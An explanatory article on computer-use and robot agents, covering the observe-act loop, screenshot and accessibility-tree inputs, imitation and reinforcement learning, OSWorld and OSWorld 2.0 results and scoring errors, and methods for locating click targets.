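# Language-model agents that operate screens and robots: grounding, memory, planning and safety

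## What does it mean for a language model to operate a screen or a robot?

A computer-use agent is a language-model system that operates software through its graphical interface (the windows, menus and buttons that people use), sometimes with code as well. A robot agent is a system in which a language model directs or produces the movements of a robot. In both cases the model's output changes something outside the model, and the model then receives new input showing the result. The main argument for agents that work through the screen is that they can in principle use any software a person can. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, a survey of how such agents learn, point out that much software has no programming interface, including old systems in finance and healthcare.

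### One step on a desktop

In the running example from Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, a user asks an agent to save a picture of a cat to the desktop. The model has no mouse or display, so a program around it, the harness, sends it the user's instruction and a screenshot. The model replies with a short piece of structured text, such as left_click at [512, 742], which means a click 512 pixels from the left edge of the screenshot and 742 from the top. The harness performs the click on a real or virtual machine and sends back a new screenshot. This cycle repeats until the model replies in ordinary text without an action, or until the harness reaches a limit on the number of cycles. Google's documentation for its own computer-use model describes the same process.

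Each round of observing, deciding and acting is a step. A step can include several actions, such as clicking on the address bar, typing a query and taking a screenshot. The harness runs them in order and stops at the first failure, because later actions usually depend on earlier ones. For example, typed text goes to whatever the preceding click selected.

The harness must also convert the model's coordinates to positions on the real display. Models accept images only up to a certain size, so the harness often shrinks the screenshot, and the model's coordinates then refer to the smaller image. On the 1512-by-982-pixel display in Anthropic's sample code, the screenshot shrinks to about 88% of its original width and height, so a click at (512, 742) in the screenshot belongs at about (582, 843) on the display. A harness that skips the conversion will click 70 pixels too far left and 101 too high,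 so some misclicks that look like the model's mistakes are bugs in the harness.

Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient GUI Agents*, write the loop in one line:

$$a_t \sim \pi(g, o_t, m_t)$$

Here $t$ counts the steps, $g$ is the user's goal, $o_t$ is the current observation (e.g., the screenshot), $m_t$ is what the agent has retained from earlier steps, and $a_t$ is the next action. The policy $\pi$ is a rule that uses $g$, $o_t$ and $m_t$ to assign a probability to each possible action. The sign $\sim$ means that the agent draws its action from those probabilities, so it can act differently in two attempts that start from the same screen. A trajectory is the full record of observations and actions in one attempt.

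The goal, the observation and the memory must all fit into the model's context window, the maximum amount of text and images it can take in at once. Its size is measured in tokens, which are small chunks of input such as a short word, part of a long word or a piece of an image. Anthropic puts one screenshot at roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens. Hu and colleagues give 50 to 200 steps as the usual length of a trajectory, so an agent that keeps one screenshot per step for 200 steps accumulates 200,000 to 360,000 tokens from screenshots alone. Qwen3-VL, a family of open models that many such agents build on, has context windows of 256,000 to a million tokens. In practice, $m_t$ therefore often contains only a selection from the past.

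### What the screen leaves out

A screenshot shows only part of the machine's state. It omits files in closed folders, rows further down a spreadsheet, the contents of the clipboard, and whether a server has accepted an order. Researchers call this partial observability. *OSWorld* (2024), a benchmark of desktop tasks, therefore defines a task as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the machine has a true state $s_t$, the agent receives only an observation $o_t$ of it, an action moves the machine to a new state $s_{t+1}$, and a reward function scores the result.

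A limited view of the screen matters because an agent can act sensibly on what it sees and still do damage. In *AgentProg*, Tian, Wen and colleagues (2026) asked a phone agent to delete all calendar events on "this Saturday". The agent got the phone's date wrong and deleted the Saturday events of several different weeks. Tian and colleagues regard the problem as worse on phones than on desktops because a small display shows fewer elements at a time. Some harnesses compensate by sending the agent extra information with the screenshot. The test environment in *ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark of professional software, supplies the clipboard's contents and the titles of all open windows.

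### Three ways to describe a screen

A screenshot shows everything the machine has drawn, including colours, layout, charts and greyed-out buttons. Screenshots are also available on every platform, so *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) uses them by default in a benchmark that spans Windows, Linux, macOS, iPhones, Android and the web. But a screenshot doesn't list which shapes are buttons, so the model has to identify them from the pixels and then produce exact coordinates. Small text can also become illegible when the harness shrinks the image, so Anthropic's toolset includes a zoom action.

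The accessibility tree is the structured list of interface elements that an operating system or browser gives to screen readers, the programs that read an interface aloud to blind users. A line in the tree might read `button "Search" [ref_4]`. The agent can then ask the harness to click ref_4 without giving coordinates, and the reference still works if the button shifts down the page. The tree is also compact. In an example from *Building Browser Agents* (2025), a single form field, "Total Weight (kg)", takes up more than 100 lines of a web page's source code but only a few lines of the tree.

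The tree contains only what developers put into it. In *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) counted the elements on Android screens that show no text and so need a written description, such as a magnifying-glass icon. In a collection of screens from 2024, 57% of those elements had one. Among input controls (text fields, checkboxes, switches) the share was 27%, or 31% if the grey hint text inside a field counts as a name. The overall figure is a lower bound because some of the undescribed images are only decorative. Even so, descriptions are missing most often from the controls where an agent has to enter data. According to Anthropic's *Browser use tool* documentation, drawing canvases, embedded video, remote desktops and frames that a page loads from another site have no useful entry in the tree at all.

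On web pages, an agent can also read the page's own structure. Browsers hold every page as a tree of elements called the document object model (DOM), which includes text below the visible area, link addresses and attributes that never appear on screen. The DOM is the most complete of the three descriptions and by far the largest. Bai and colleagues cite raw DOM inputs of up to 800,000 tokens for one page, several hundred times as many as a screenshot takes, although some methods compress a page to around a thousand. Most desktop programs have no DOM. *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of computer-use agents for blind people, warns that on dynamic pages the DOM, the accessibility tree and the visible page may differ.

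Given these trade-offs, many systems mix the sources. *Tactile* (2026) uses accessibility data where it exists, then text located in the image by character recognition, and finally purely visual control. For browsers, Anthropic similarly recommends element references where the page has a usable tree and coordinates elsewhere. That seems right for building a product. Shen and colleagues' screenshot-only setting is useful for comparing models across platforms because every platform supplies the same kind of input.

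### What an agent can do

The list of actions is short. Anthropic's toolset has 17:

- five kinds of click (left, right, middle, double, triple)
- moving the pointer, dragging, and pressing or releasing the mouse button separately
- scrolling
- typing text, pressing a key or key combination, and holding a key down
- waiting
- taking a screenshot, zooming into a region, and asking where the pointer is

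Looking is itself an action, so an agent can take several other actions without looking. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes proceeds as if an action had worked without checking that it did.

Other lists of actions differ only slightly. *ProSoftArena* has 13 mouse and keyboard actions, while Shen and colleagues add touch gestures for phones and two declarations that end the task, DONE and FAIL. The way actions are carried out varies more. In *OS-Omni*, the harness turns the same click into a simulated mouse event on Linux, a tap through Android's debugging tool on an Android phone, and a call to Apple's test framework on an iPhone, without exposing these differences to the model.

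### The same loop in a robot

The same formula applies to robots. If the goal $g$ is "put the cup in the sink", then $o_t$ is one or more camera images, usually together with the current angles of the arm's joints, and $a_t$ is a movement, such as a small displacement of the gripper or a short sequence of joint positions. The environment is still only partially observable, since no camera image shows the inside of a closed drawer or the far side of the cup. In some robots, a language model picks the next subtask and a separate controller moves the arm. In others, a vision-language-action model turns images and an instruction directly into movement.

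Screens and robots differ, however, in how quickly the model must respond. A settled dialog box will still be there after the model has spent ten seconds computing, though screens can also change in that time as pages load and notifications appear. A cup that has started to slip from a robot's grip keeps slipping, so the robot needs corrections many times a second, and a large model may not produce them fast enough.

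Physical contact also complicates robot control. A click either lands on a button or misses it, but when a gripper closes on a cup, the outcome depends on friction, weight and how far the material gives. A camera picks up little of that, so the same command can lift one cup and drop another that looks identical.

A robot's actions are harder to undo than those of an agent on a test computer. Shen and colleagues can return a Linux test machine to a saved snapshot after every attempt, so failures do no lasting damage. If a robot breaks a glass, nobody can restore it that way, and someone has to put the unbroken glasses back before the next trial. Actions on live software can also be irreversible, and Hu and colleagues mention accidental deletions and unintended purchases. But a developer can usually build a disposable copy of a desktop, whereas the robot's equivalent is a simulation, which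 only approximates the contact forces.

### How agents learn to act

In imitation learning, a model trains on recordings of people doing tasks and learns to predict what the person did next, given the goal and the screen. The method is simple, and it is safe because the model touches no live system during training. However, errors can compound when the agent acts on its own. If it errs at a small rate $\epsilon$ per step, the expected number of errors over $H$ steps grows like $H\epsilon$ as long as the agent stays in situations similar to those in the recordings. But one wrong click can lead to a screen that the recordings don't cover, where further errors are more likely. In the worst case, the expected number of errors grows like $H^2\epsilon$, so doubling the length of a task quadruples it.

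In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and receives a reward, and training makes the actions in well-rewarded attempts more likely. For screen tasks the reward is typically 1 if the task ends in the right state and 0 otherwise. A widespread method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 made popular. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt $i$ gets a score relative to its group, the advantage:

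$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If only the first of four attempts succeeds, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation (dividing by four) of about 0.43. The successful attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43 ≈ 1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.43 ≈ −0.58. Training then makes what the model did in the first attempt more likely and what it did in the others less likely, while a penalty term keeps the model close to its earlier version. A success gets a larger advantage when it is rarer. If two of the four attempts had succeeded, each success would have had an advantage of +1 and each failure −1.

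The formula has two drawbacks. It gives a whole attempt a single number, so if an attempt fails because of one bad click out of 50, the failure counts against all 50. And if all four attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from them. UI-TARS is a series of agents from ByteDance trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. According to Hu and colleagues, it addresses the second problem by storing past successes and drawing on them when every reward in a batch is zero.

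### From scripts to products

Automating a screen is much older than language models. Hu and colleagues date the first phase from the 1990s to the 2010s, when scripts and robotic process automation tools replayed recorded clicks. These were useful for repetitive office work, but a moved button could break the script. From about 2015, researchers applied reinforcement learning to small artificial web pages, as in World of Bits (2017). The resulting agents learned by trial and error but performed poorly on unfamiliar layouts. The current phase began in 2023 with models that could take in images and text, and so interpret an interface that nobody had scripted.

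On 22 October 2024 Anthropic released computer use, a component for developers, as a public beta. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) described it as "at times cumbersome and error-prone" and named scrolling, dragging and zooming as difficulties. The programmer Willison (2024) noted the same day, in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability*, that developers had to supply the computer for the model to work on and send in the screenshots themselves. OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator and the model behind it, Computer-Using Agent.

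By late 2026, products came with the harness built in. Google added computer use to its Gemini app for Mac on 19 November 2026 for paying subscribers in the United States, as Appleosophy's *Gemini app on Mac gains support for computer use* (2026) reported that day. Google's *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac* describes an agent that works across local files, desktop applications and the web in its own background window, which leaves the user's pointer free. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic already had comparable features, according to TechRadar's *Google Gemini can now take control of your Mac*.

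## How much real computer work can agents finish?

On short desktop tasks, the best models now succeed more often than people did in the study that set the human baseline, but on long tasks they usually leave something unfinished or wrong. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official standings from 7 August 2026, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% on a test where a typical task takes a person about two minutes. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), where the median task takes about 1.6 hours, the best model completed 20.6%. XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, leads the work on both benchmarks.

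### How OSWorld scores an agent

The original *OSWorld* has 369 tasks in ordinary programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and the image editor GIMP. Each task has a setup file that puts a virtual machine into its starting state, with the right documents in place and programs open. When the agent stops, a scoring script retrieves files and settings from the machine and checks whether they match the goal. The agent passes or fails on that check alone, regardless of whether it used, for example, a menu command or a keyboard shortcut.

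This method needs a reliable starting state and a script that accepts every correct answer, and the first version fell short on both. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes about 300 problems that AI companies and other users had reported. One task was to paste a screenshot at the cursor. The setup file pressed the down arrow eight times to put the cursor on the ninth line, but on a slow machine LibreOffice might still be loading, so the cursor could end up elsewhere and a correct paste would be marked wrong. Another task was to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document, and the script rejected one of the two reasonable ways to treat the blank line between them.

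Live websites also caused problems because their layouts changed or they required visitors to prove they were human. Some teams had modified tasks on their own copies of the benchmark to get higher scores, which made published results hard to compare.

About ten people spent roughly two months repairing the benchmark. They mostly rewrote the scoring scripts rather than the tasks, so that new scores would be roughly comparable with old ones. XLANG Lab also began running submitted agents itself on standard cloud machines. It released the corrected benchmark, OSWorld-Verified, in July 2025.

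### From 12% to 90%

When *OSWorld* came out in April 2024, the best model completed 12.24% of the tasks and people completed 72.36%. By July 2025 the leading system, CoACT-1, had reached 60.76%. In Yutori's copy of the standings, the earliest entry above the human figure is Simular's Agent S3, dated 11 December 2025, at 72.6%. Agent S3 ran each task ten times and picked one attempt; its single attempts averaged 66.0%. In March 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 75.0%, up from 47.3% for GPT-5.2, according to Digitalic's *GPT-5.4 supera l’uomo nei task desktop*. By August the top entry was Intelligence-Indeed Agent, at 90.2%. It wraps models in a larger program and can run code as well as click. Among single models working from screenshots alone, Claude Fable 5 led with 86.0%, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with 83.4%.

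An agent can beat the human baseline and still fail about a quarter of the tasks, because the people in the original study completed only 72% of them. The human and agent scores also aren't fully comparable. XLANG Lab kept the original human score when it corrected the benchmark, so the two figures come from partly different scoring scripts.

The tasks are also easy in ways that office work often isn't. Digitalic reports criticism from the research organisation Epoch AI that many take fewer than ten steps. About 15% can be done with only a text terminal, and another 30% allow shortcuts through Python scripts. Roughly 10% depend on web data that changes over time.

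Small differences near the top of the table deserve little weight because nearly every entry comes from a single run. H Company's Holo3 has two runs, and their scores had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, almost as much as the 2.6-point gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5. The step limit also affects scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100.

### Whole workflows instead of short errands

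XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026, with 108 tasks meant to resemble complete pieces of work. The median time people need for a task is about 48 times that of the first version, and around 70% of the tasks take a skilled person more than an hour. Three-quarters involve at least two applications or web services. To avoid the trouble with live sites, XLANG Lab built 31 websites, including imitations of Gmail, Slack, an online bank and a travel-booking site, and can reset them to a known state before each attempt.

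One task is to file an expense claim. The agent has to read a guide to the company's account codes, fill in an old reimbursement website, find the receipts in an email inbox and match them against bank charges. The form also needs personal details that appear only in an earlier claim.

Two features make the tasks more like a job. First, some instructions arrive after the agent has started. In a purchasing task, a manager posts budget rules and approved vendors in a chat channel. While the agent is working, new messages grant an exception for one item, then raise the hardware budget and change the approved vendor. An agent that doesn't check the channel again will fill in the form using outdated rules, even if it makes every click correctly.

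The second is a simulated user, played by another language model, that answers questions using only information the task's designers specified. In a visa task, the financial certificate on file shows $12,000, but the programme costs $18,000. The agent should stop and ask for more evidence, but weaker agents submitted the incomplete application.

Scoring still depends on the final state, but each task has an average of 27.25 checks, which the agent can satisfy in any order. Scripts do most of the checking. A language model judges matters such as whether an email suits its context, and these judgments make up 11.5% of the total score. Two people also completed every task to confirm that it was solvable and to estimate how long it takes.

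Whether these tasks are "real work" is partly a matter of judgment. XLANG Lab interviewed practitioners, but about 90% of the tasks came from annotators the lab had trained. The annotators learned the professional software from tutorials, documentation and their own experiments, then built tasks around workflows they found in online discussions and in their own jobs. The tasks therefore look like professional work to well-informed outsiders, which is weaker evidence than professionals accepting the results.

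### Half the checks, a fifth of the tasks

Epoch AI, which republishes the benchmark's results, describes binary completion as the share of tasks in which every check passes. The partial score is the average share of a task's checks that pass, with some checks weighted more heavily than others. The table shows each model's best result from June 2026 with a limit of 500 steps. The last column divides the average cost of an attempt by the completion rate, so it includes the money spent on failed attempts.

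| Model | Binary completion | Partial score | Cost per attempt | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 | $351 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.60 | $185 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 | $196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22.30 | $269 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.40 | $52 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | $6.60 | $143 |
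| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% | $3.80 | $136 |

The same models do far better on the older test. Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, and The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 78.7% on OSWorld.

Some gap between the two measures is inevitable, since one failed check out of 27 is enough to sink a task. Suppose that each of $n$ checks passed independently with probability $p$. The chance of passing them all would be

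$$P(\text{complete}) = p^n$$

If checks passed or failed independently, with $p = 0.548$ and $n = 27$, the chance of passing every check in a task would be about one in 11 million. An agent would have to pass 97.5% of the checks to finish half of its tasks. Opus 4.8 finished about a fifth of its tasks with a much lower pass rate, so its checks are not independent. Its failures are concentrated in some tasks, while it passes every check in others.

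Opus 4.8 gets full marks on 20.6% of tasks and averages 54.8% across all of them, so it must average about 43% on the tasks it doesn't finish. The same arithmetic gives GPT-5.5 about 42%, so the advantage of Opus 4.8 lies almost entirely in finishing more often. *OSWorld 2.0* reaches a similar conclusion from the token counts. Opus 4.8 produced six times as many tokens per task as GPT-5.5, and its partial score was only about five points higher, but it completed 20.6% of tasks compared with 13.0%. Extra steps did little for GPT-5.5, whose completion rate stayed near 14% whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps.

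The right measure depends on whether a person will check the result. If someone is going to review and correct a draft, partial progress may save time. Binary completion is the better guide to work that nobody checks, because an expense claim with the wrong account code can be returned even if the agent filled in every other field correctly. Cost per completed task leaves out the work of checking. MiniMax M3's figure is only $52, but it fails more than 19 attempts out of 20, and somebody has to find the few that succeeded.

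### Long tasks, and easy ones

Completion falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 finished 20 to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in this part of the analysis finished more than 10% of the tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes. None finished any task longer than that, although partial scores on the longest workflows stayed high.

The zero for the longest tasks is less reliable than the overall downward trend, because splitting 108 tasks by length leaves few in each group. If the longest group held 15 tasks, for example, an agent with a true success rate of 18% would still have a 5% chance of finishing none.

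Length explains only part of the difficulty, however. XLANG Lab sorted the tasks by human time (under 30 minutes is easy, over two hours is hard) and separately by the average partial score of five models (above 0.7 is easy, below 0.3 is hard). Of the tasks that were hard for people, 76.3% were also hard for agents. But of the tasks that were easy for people, only 11.1% were easy for agents and 44.4% were hard. Those two shares equal one ninth and four ninths, so the group may contain as few as nine tasks, and the 11.1% may be a single task. I put more weight on the reason for the mismatch than on the percentage. A person closes a moving pop-up without thinking, whereas an agent working from occasional screenshots clicks where the button used to be. A person can also play back an edited video and see at once that a transition is wrong.

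A popular way to forecast progress is to track the length of the tasks agents can finish, measured by how long they take a person. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that this length is the main factor in whether agents succeed at software engineering tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, however, it is a better predictor of how many steps an agent will take than of whether the agent will succeed. An agent that can finish longer programming tasks may therefore not be able to finish desktop tasks that take a person equally long.

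XLANG Lab also tagged the tasks with ten kinds of challenge. Agents scored lowest on four of them:

- inferring information that the instruction doesn't give, such as the personal details in the old expense claim (43 tasks)
- keeping track of many rows, records or edits (43 tasks)
- deciding which of several conflicting sources to follow (39 tasks)
- revising a plan when new information arrives partway through (10 tasks)

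A low score on tasks tagged with a challenge doesn't prove that the challenge caused the failures, since most tasks contain other difficulties. The researchers therefore checked in three models' trajectories whether the agent handled the challenge, failed because of it, or never reached it. The failures again clustered around information that the agent had to recover and keep up to date. Clicking and coding were seldom the main obstacle in these long tasks.

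The strongest models did differ on other kinds of tasks. On tasks that need visual precision, GPT-5.5 had a partial score of 51.2% and Opus 4.7 had 43.9%. On tasks that require asking the user a question, Opus 4.7 scored higher, with 52.0% to GPT-5.5's 43.1%, but there were only six such tasks.

### Scores since June 2026

Newer models have raised the partial scores considerably. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement from September 2026, gives these partial scores:

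- GPT-6 Astra: 72.6%
- Claude Opus 5: 70.2%
- GPT-5.6 Sol: 65.7%

In OpenAI's latency simulations, Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol roughly 75. The scores come from an August release of the benchmark and cover only the tasks that work without internet access, so they aren't directly comparable with the 54.8% that Opus 4.8 scored on the full set in June. Still, the rise is probably too large to be due only to the change of tasks.

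Astra's 72.6% isn't comparable to the 72.36% that people scored on the original *OSWorld*. The human figure is the share of short tasks that people completed, while Astra's is the average share of checks it passed on long tasks. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the share of tasks Astra fully completed, and that can't be reliably calculated from the partial score.

Two other results show how loosely the partial and binary measures are connected. Steel.dev, a site that collects benchmark scores, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% partial and 41.7% binary, and Simular's agent Sai at 73.0% partial and 28.25% binary. Their partial scores differ by about five points and their binary scores by more than 13. Both results come from the developers themselves. Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading for its run, and Simular is one of the organisations behind the benchmark. If Simular's price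 of $15.70 per attempt is accurate, Sai costs about $56 per completed task, roughly a sixth of the cost for Opus 4.8.

The best binary result doubled from 20.6% in June to 41.7% in September, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. I think an improvement is believable, since several developers report large gains. Even on the higher figure, agents left more than half of these workflows incomplete.

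Agents seem to follow the same pattern on long phone and website tasks. Ellis reports in *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* that Shen and colleagues' cross-platform tests found significant gaps between agents and people on long workflows, and uneven performance across platforms.

### When the score is wrong

All of these figures depend on correct scoring. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, July 2026) checked 150 published trajectories that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two language models reviewed every trajectory, including the screenshots. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of them, including every case where the models disagreed.

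They concluded that 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.4 to 22.0%. In 16 cases the agent had done the task but the scoring script rejected the result. In seven more, the task was impossible or something outside the agent's control blocked it. One OSWorld task, for instance, was to display the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery. Five other cases remained unclear.

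The error rate varied a lot between benchmarks. It was 17.5% on OSWorld (ten of 57 verdicts) and 21.7% on WebArena (five of 23), a set of tasks on imitation websites. One WebArena agent correctly listed five book recommendations but still received a fail. AssistantBench, which uses the live web, also had an error rate of 21.7%, but its errors came from broken search engines and tests that check whether a visitor is human. On WorkArena, which checks records in the office software ServiceNow, the reviewers found no wrong verdicts among 24. These samples are small, so the figures for individual benchmarks are only rough.

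Grading errors are large enough to make the top models hard to rank. In the OSWorld sample, eight of 57 recorded failures (14%) were actually successes. If the same share applied to Opus 5, which fails 16.6% of the tasks, its score would rise by about 2.3 points, close to the 2.6-point gap between it and Fable 5. This correction is much too small to explain the drop in scores from OSWorld-Verified to OSWorld 2.0.

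That left 122 genuine failures, which Dong and colleagues classified by the earliest mistake that caused the attempt to fail. Problems with checking and feedback accounted for 48 (39.3%). In 36 of those, the agent kept repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". Planning failures accounted for 43 (35.2%), mostly because agents got stuck in loops or violated the instructions. Only 17 (13.9%) were execution errors, including nine clicks on the wrong place or control. The other 14 didn't fit the scheme or were too ambiguous to place. These categories are less certain than the verdicts, because the two language models agreed only moderately about them.

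The audit covered only recorded failures, so it doesn't show how many recorded successes were wrong. Correcting any of those would lower the scores. For example, an agent might produce a file that passes the script's checks but ignore an instruction the script doesn't test.

*OSWorld-Pro* (Yi Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals, and language models calibrated against human judgments decide whether the agent met each one. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. Some of the difference may come from attempts that reached an acceptable end state without meeting every subgoal. It could also come from a different selection of tasks or stricter judges, and the two totals alone are not enough to separate these explanations.

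## How does an agent find the right place to click?

Grounding is the step that turns an intended target, such as "the Save button", into the exact place or element to act on. For an agent that works from screenshots, it is a function that takes a screenshot $s$ and a description $d$ of the target and returns a point on the screen:

$$f(s, d) = (x, y)$$

*SeeClick* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) counts a prediction as correct if the point falls inside the box that annotators drew around the target, and accuracy is the share of correct predictions. A miss by three pixels counts the same as a miss by three hundred. Later benchmarks use the same rule. The paper's own benchmark, ScreenSpot, has more than 1,200 instructions for over 600 screenshots of phones, desktops and websites.

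### Small targets on large screens

Suppose a harness shrinks a 3840×2160 screen to 1280×720 before sending it to the model. Every length becomes a third as long, so a 24-pixel-wide icon is now 8 pixels wide. If the model aims at the icon's centre but is off by 5 pixels, the error grows to 15 pixels when the harness converts the point back to the real screen. The icon's edge is 12 pixels from its centre, so the click misses.

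Now suppose the harness sends a 1280×720 crop of the screen at full resolution. The icon is still 24 pixels wide, the same 5-pixel error stays at 5 pixels, and the click lands. In general, if the image shrinks by a factor $k$, a model aiming at the centre of a target $w$ pixels wide can afford an error of

$$e < \frac{w}{2k}$$

pixels in the image it receives. That is 4 pixels for the shrunken screenshot and 12 for the crop.

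But the crop covers only a ninth of the screen, so something has to choose the right ninth first. The harness must also add the crop's position to the model's answer. If the crop's top-left corner is at (2000, 900) and the model picks (640, 300), the harness should click at (2640, 1200).

*ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for this problem. It has 1,581 instructions, each with its own full-screen screenshot, from professional programs such as AutoCAD, Photoshop and MATLAB as well as office software and operating systems. People with at least five years' experience of a program recorded the screenshots, where possible during their normal work, and marked the targets. The average target covers 0.07% of the image, compared with 2.01% in ScreenSpot. On a 3840×2160 screen, 0.07% equals a square about 76 pixels wide, so the 24-pixel icon is a hard case even compared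 with this benchmark's average target.

When the benchmark appeared in January 2025, the best model, OS-Atlas-7B, scored 18.9%. SeeClick, which Cheng and colleagues had trained to locate interface elements, scored 1.1%, compared with 53.4% on the original ScreenSpot. GPT-4o scored 0.8%.

### Lists, numbered marks and coordinates

An agent can choose a page element from a list instead of giving coordinates. The harness extracts the elements from the page's code and filters them, and the model names the one to click. This prevents clicks from landing between two buttons, but the model can't choose an element that is missing from the list.

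A related method, Set-of-Mark, draws a numbered label on each element in the screenshot, and the model outputs a number. The model can use the layout as well, although the labels may hide parts of a crowded screen. The harness must still locate the elements before it can label them.

SeeClick instead writes the position as ordinary text. An answer such as "click (0.49, 0.40)" means 49% of the way across and 40% of the way down. Training such a model takes many pairs of descriptions and positions, which are easy to extract from web pages because their code records both. Cheng and colleagues collected about 300,000 pages. The number of decimals also limits precision. With two decimals, neighbouring positions on a 3840-pixel-wide screen are about 38 pixels apart, more than the width of the 24-pixel icon.

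Gou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do*, split the work between two models. A planner decides what to do and describes the target in words, such as "the heart button under the Pokémon shirt". A separate grounding model, UGround, turns the description into coordinates. Because the models are separate, developers can replace the planner without retraining UGround. The researchers trained UGround on 10 million elements, with descriptions based on appearance, position or function.

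The wording of the description affected accuracy. UGround scored 73.3% on ScreenSpot with short instructions written by people, and 81.4% when GPT-4o first rewrote them as fuller descriptions.

Gou and colleagues also compared the methods on recorded web tasks, with GPT-4 as the planner throughout. The agent picked the correct element in:

- 42.3% of steps when choosing from a list
- 25.6% with numbered marks, on a smaller sample of tasks
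- 29.6% with coordinates from SeeClick
- 44.8% with coordinates from UGround

The gap between the two coordinate models is much larger than the gap between UGround and the list. So in 2024, the quality of the grounding model mattered more than the choice between coordinates and a list.

### Looking a second time

The simplest way to zoom is to let the model guess where to click, crop the area around the guess, and let it guess again. With OS-Atlas-7B, this raised the ScreenSpot-Pro score from 18.9% to 40.2%. The best crop was 1024×1024 pixels. At 512×512, the score was only 25.1%, probably because the crop cut away the surroundings that help identify a control.

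This method fails if the first guess is in the wrong part of the screen. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the instruction was to delete a file or folder, but the first guess landed on a file tab in a background window, so the crop excluded the correct button in the open file manager. Their method, ScreenSeekeR, uses GPT-4o to suggest which panels or neighbouring controls to search near, and it reached 48.1%. GPT-4o could rarely give the exact position of a control on these screens, but it often predicted the general area correctly.

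Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *MHVF*, deal with bad first guesses by following up several at once:

1. The model locates the target once in its normal mode and eight more times with some randomness. The harness groups nearby answers and keeps up to four regions.
2. The harness enlarges each region, and the model locates the target again inside it.
3. The harness draws a red ring at each new location. The model then answers yes or no to whether the ringed element fits the instruction.
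4. The process repeats inside the region with the best answer, using six new guesses and up to three smaller regions. The harness clicks the candidate with the highest score from either round.

The score in steps 3 and 4 compares the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers:

$$m = \log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no})$$

This method needs no extra training. It raised the score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose open model, from 23.6% to 53.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro. UI-Venus-Ground-7B, which was already trained in grounding, went from 50.3% to 66.6%. But each click takes up to 29 model outputs, seven of them one-word answers. The method also lowered the score of GTA1-7B, another specialised model, by three points on a benchmark that covers several platforms.

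Other zooming methods add similar overhead. Bai and colleagues cite one that can double the time per prediction and another, RegionFocus, that adds an average of 66.8% overhead per trajectory. Zooming therefore makes most sense when the target is small or the model's prediction is uncertain.

### Rewarding a hit or a near miss

SeeClick learned by imitating the text of correct answers. This is an awkward way to teach pointing because the training signal depends on whether the coordinates' digits match, not how far the point is from the target. A point elsewhere inside the button counts as an error, even though clicking there would work just as well.

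Reinforcement learning can reward an agent directly for where it clicks. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard recipe as GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task, with a reward of 1 for a point inside the target's box and 0 otherwise. GTA1 uses this reward. When the target is a tiny icon, every attempt may miss and score 0, which leaves GRPO no difference to learn from.

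GUI-G² replaces the hit-or-miss reward with one that falls off smoothly from the centre of the box, along a bell curve. In its simplest form, such a reward is

$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $d$ is the distance from the centre and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the reward falls. Take $\sigma$ = 20 pixels and three clicks that miss the 24-pixel icon by landing 15, 40 and 200 pixels from its centre. Their rewards are about 0.75, 0.14 and 0, so training can favour the closest one. The hit-or-miss reward would be 0 for all three. The disadvantage of the smooth reward is that it also favours the centre of a button over its edge, which makes no difference to the user.

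In Chen and colleagues' tests without zooming, models trained with the two rewards scored nearly the same. GTA1-7B scored 49.3% on ScreenSpot-Pro and 76.1% on individual steps of web tasks, while GUI-G²-7B scored 48.3% and 76.6%. The models may differ in more than their rewards, but these results give little reason to think the smooth reward is a large advantage.

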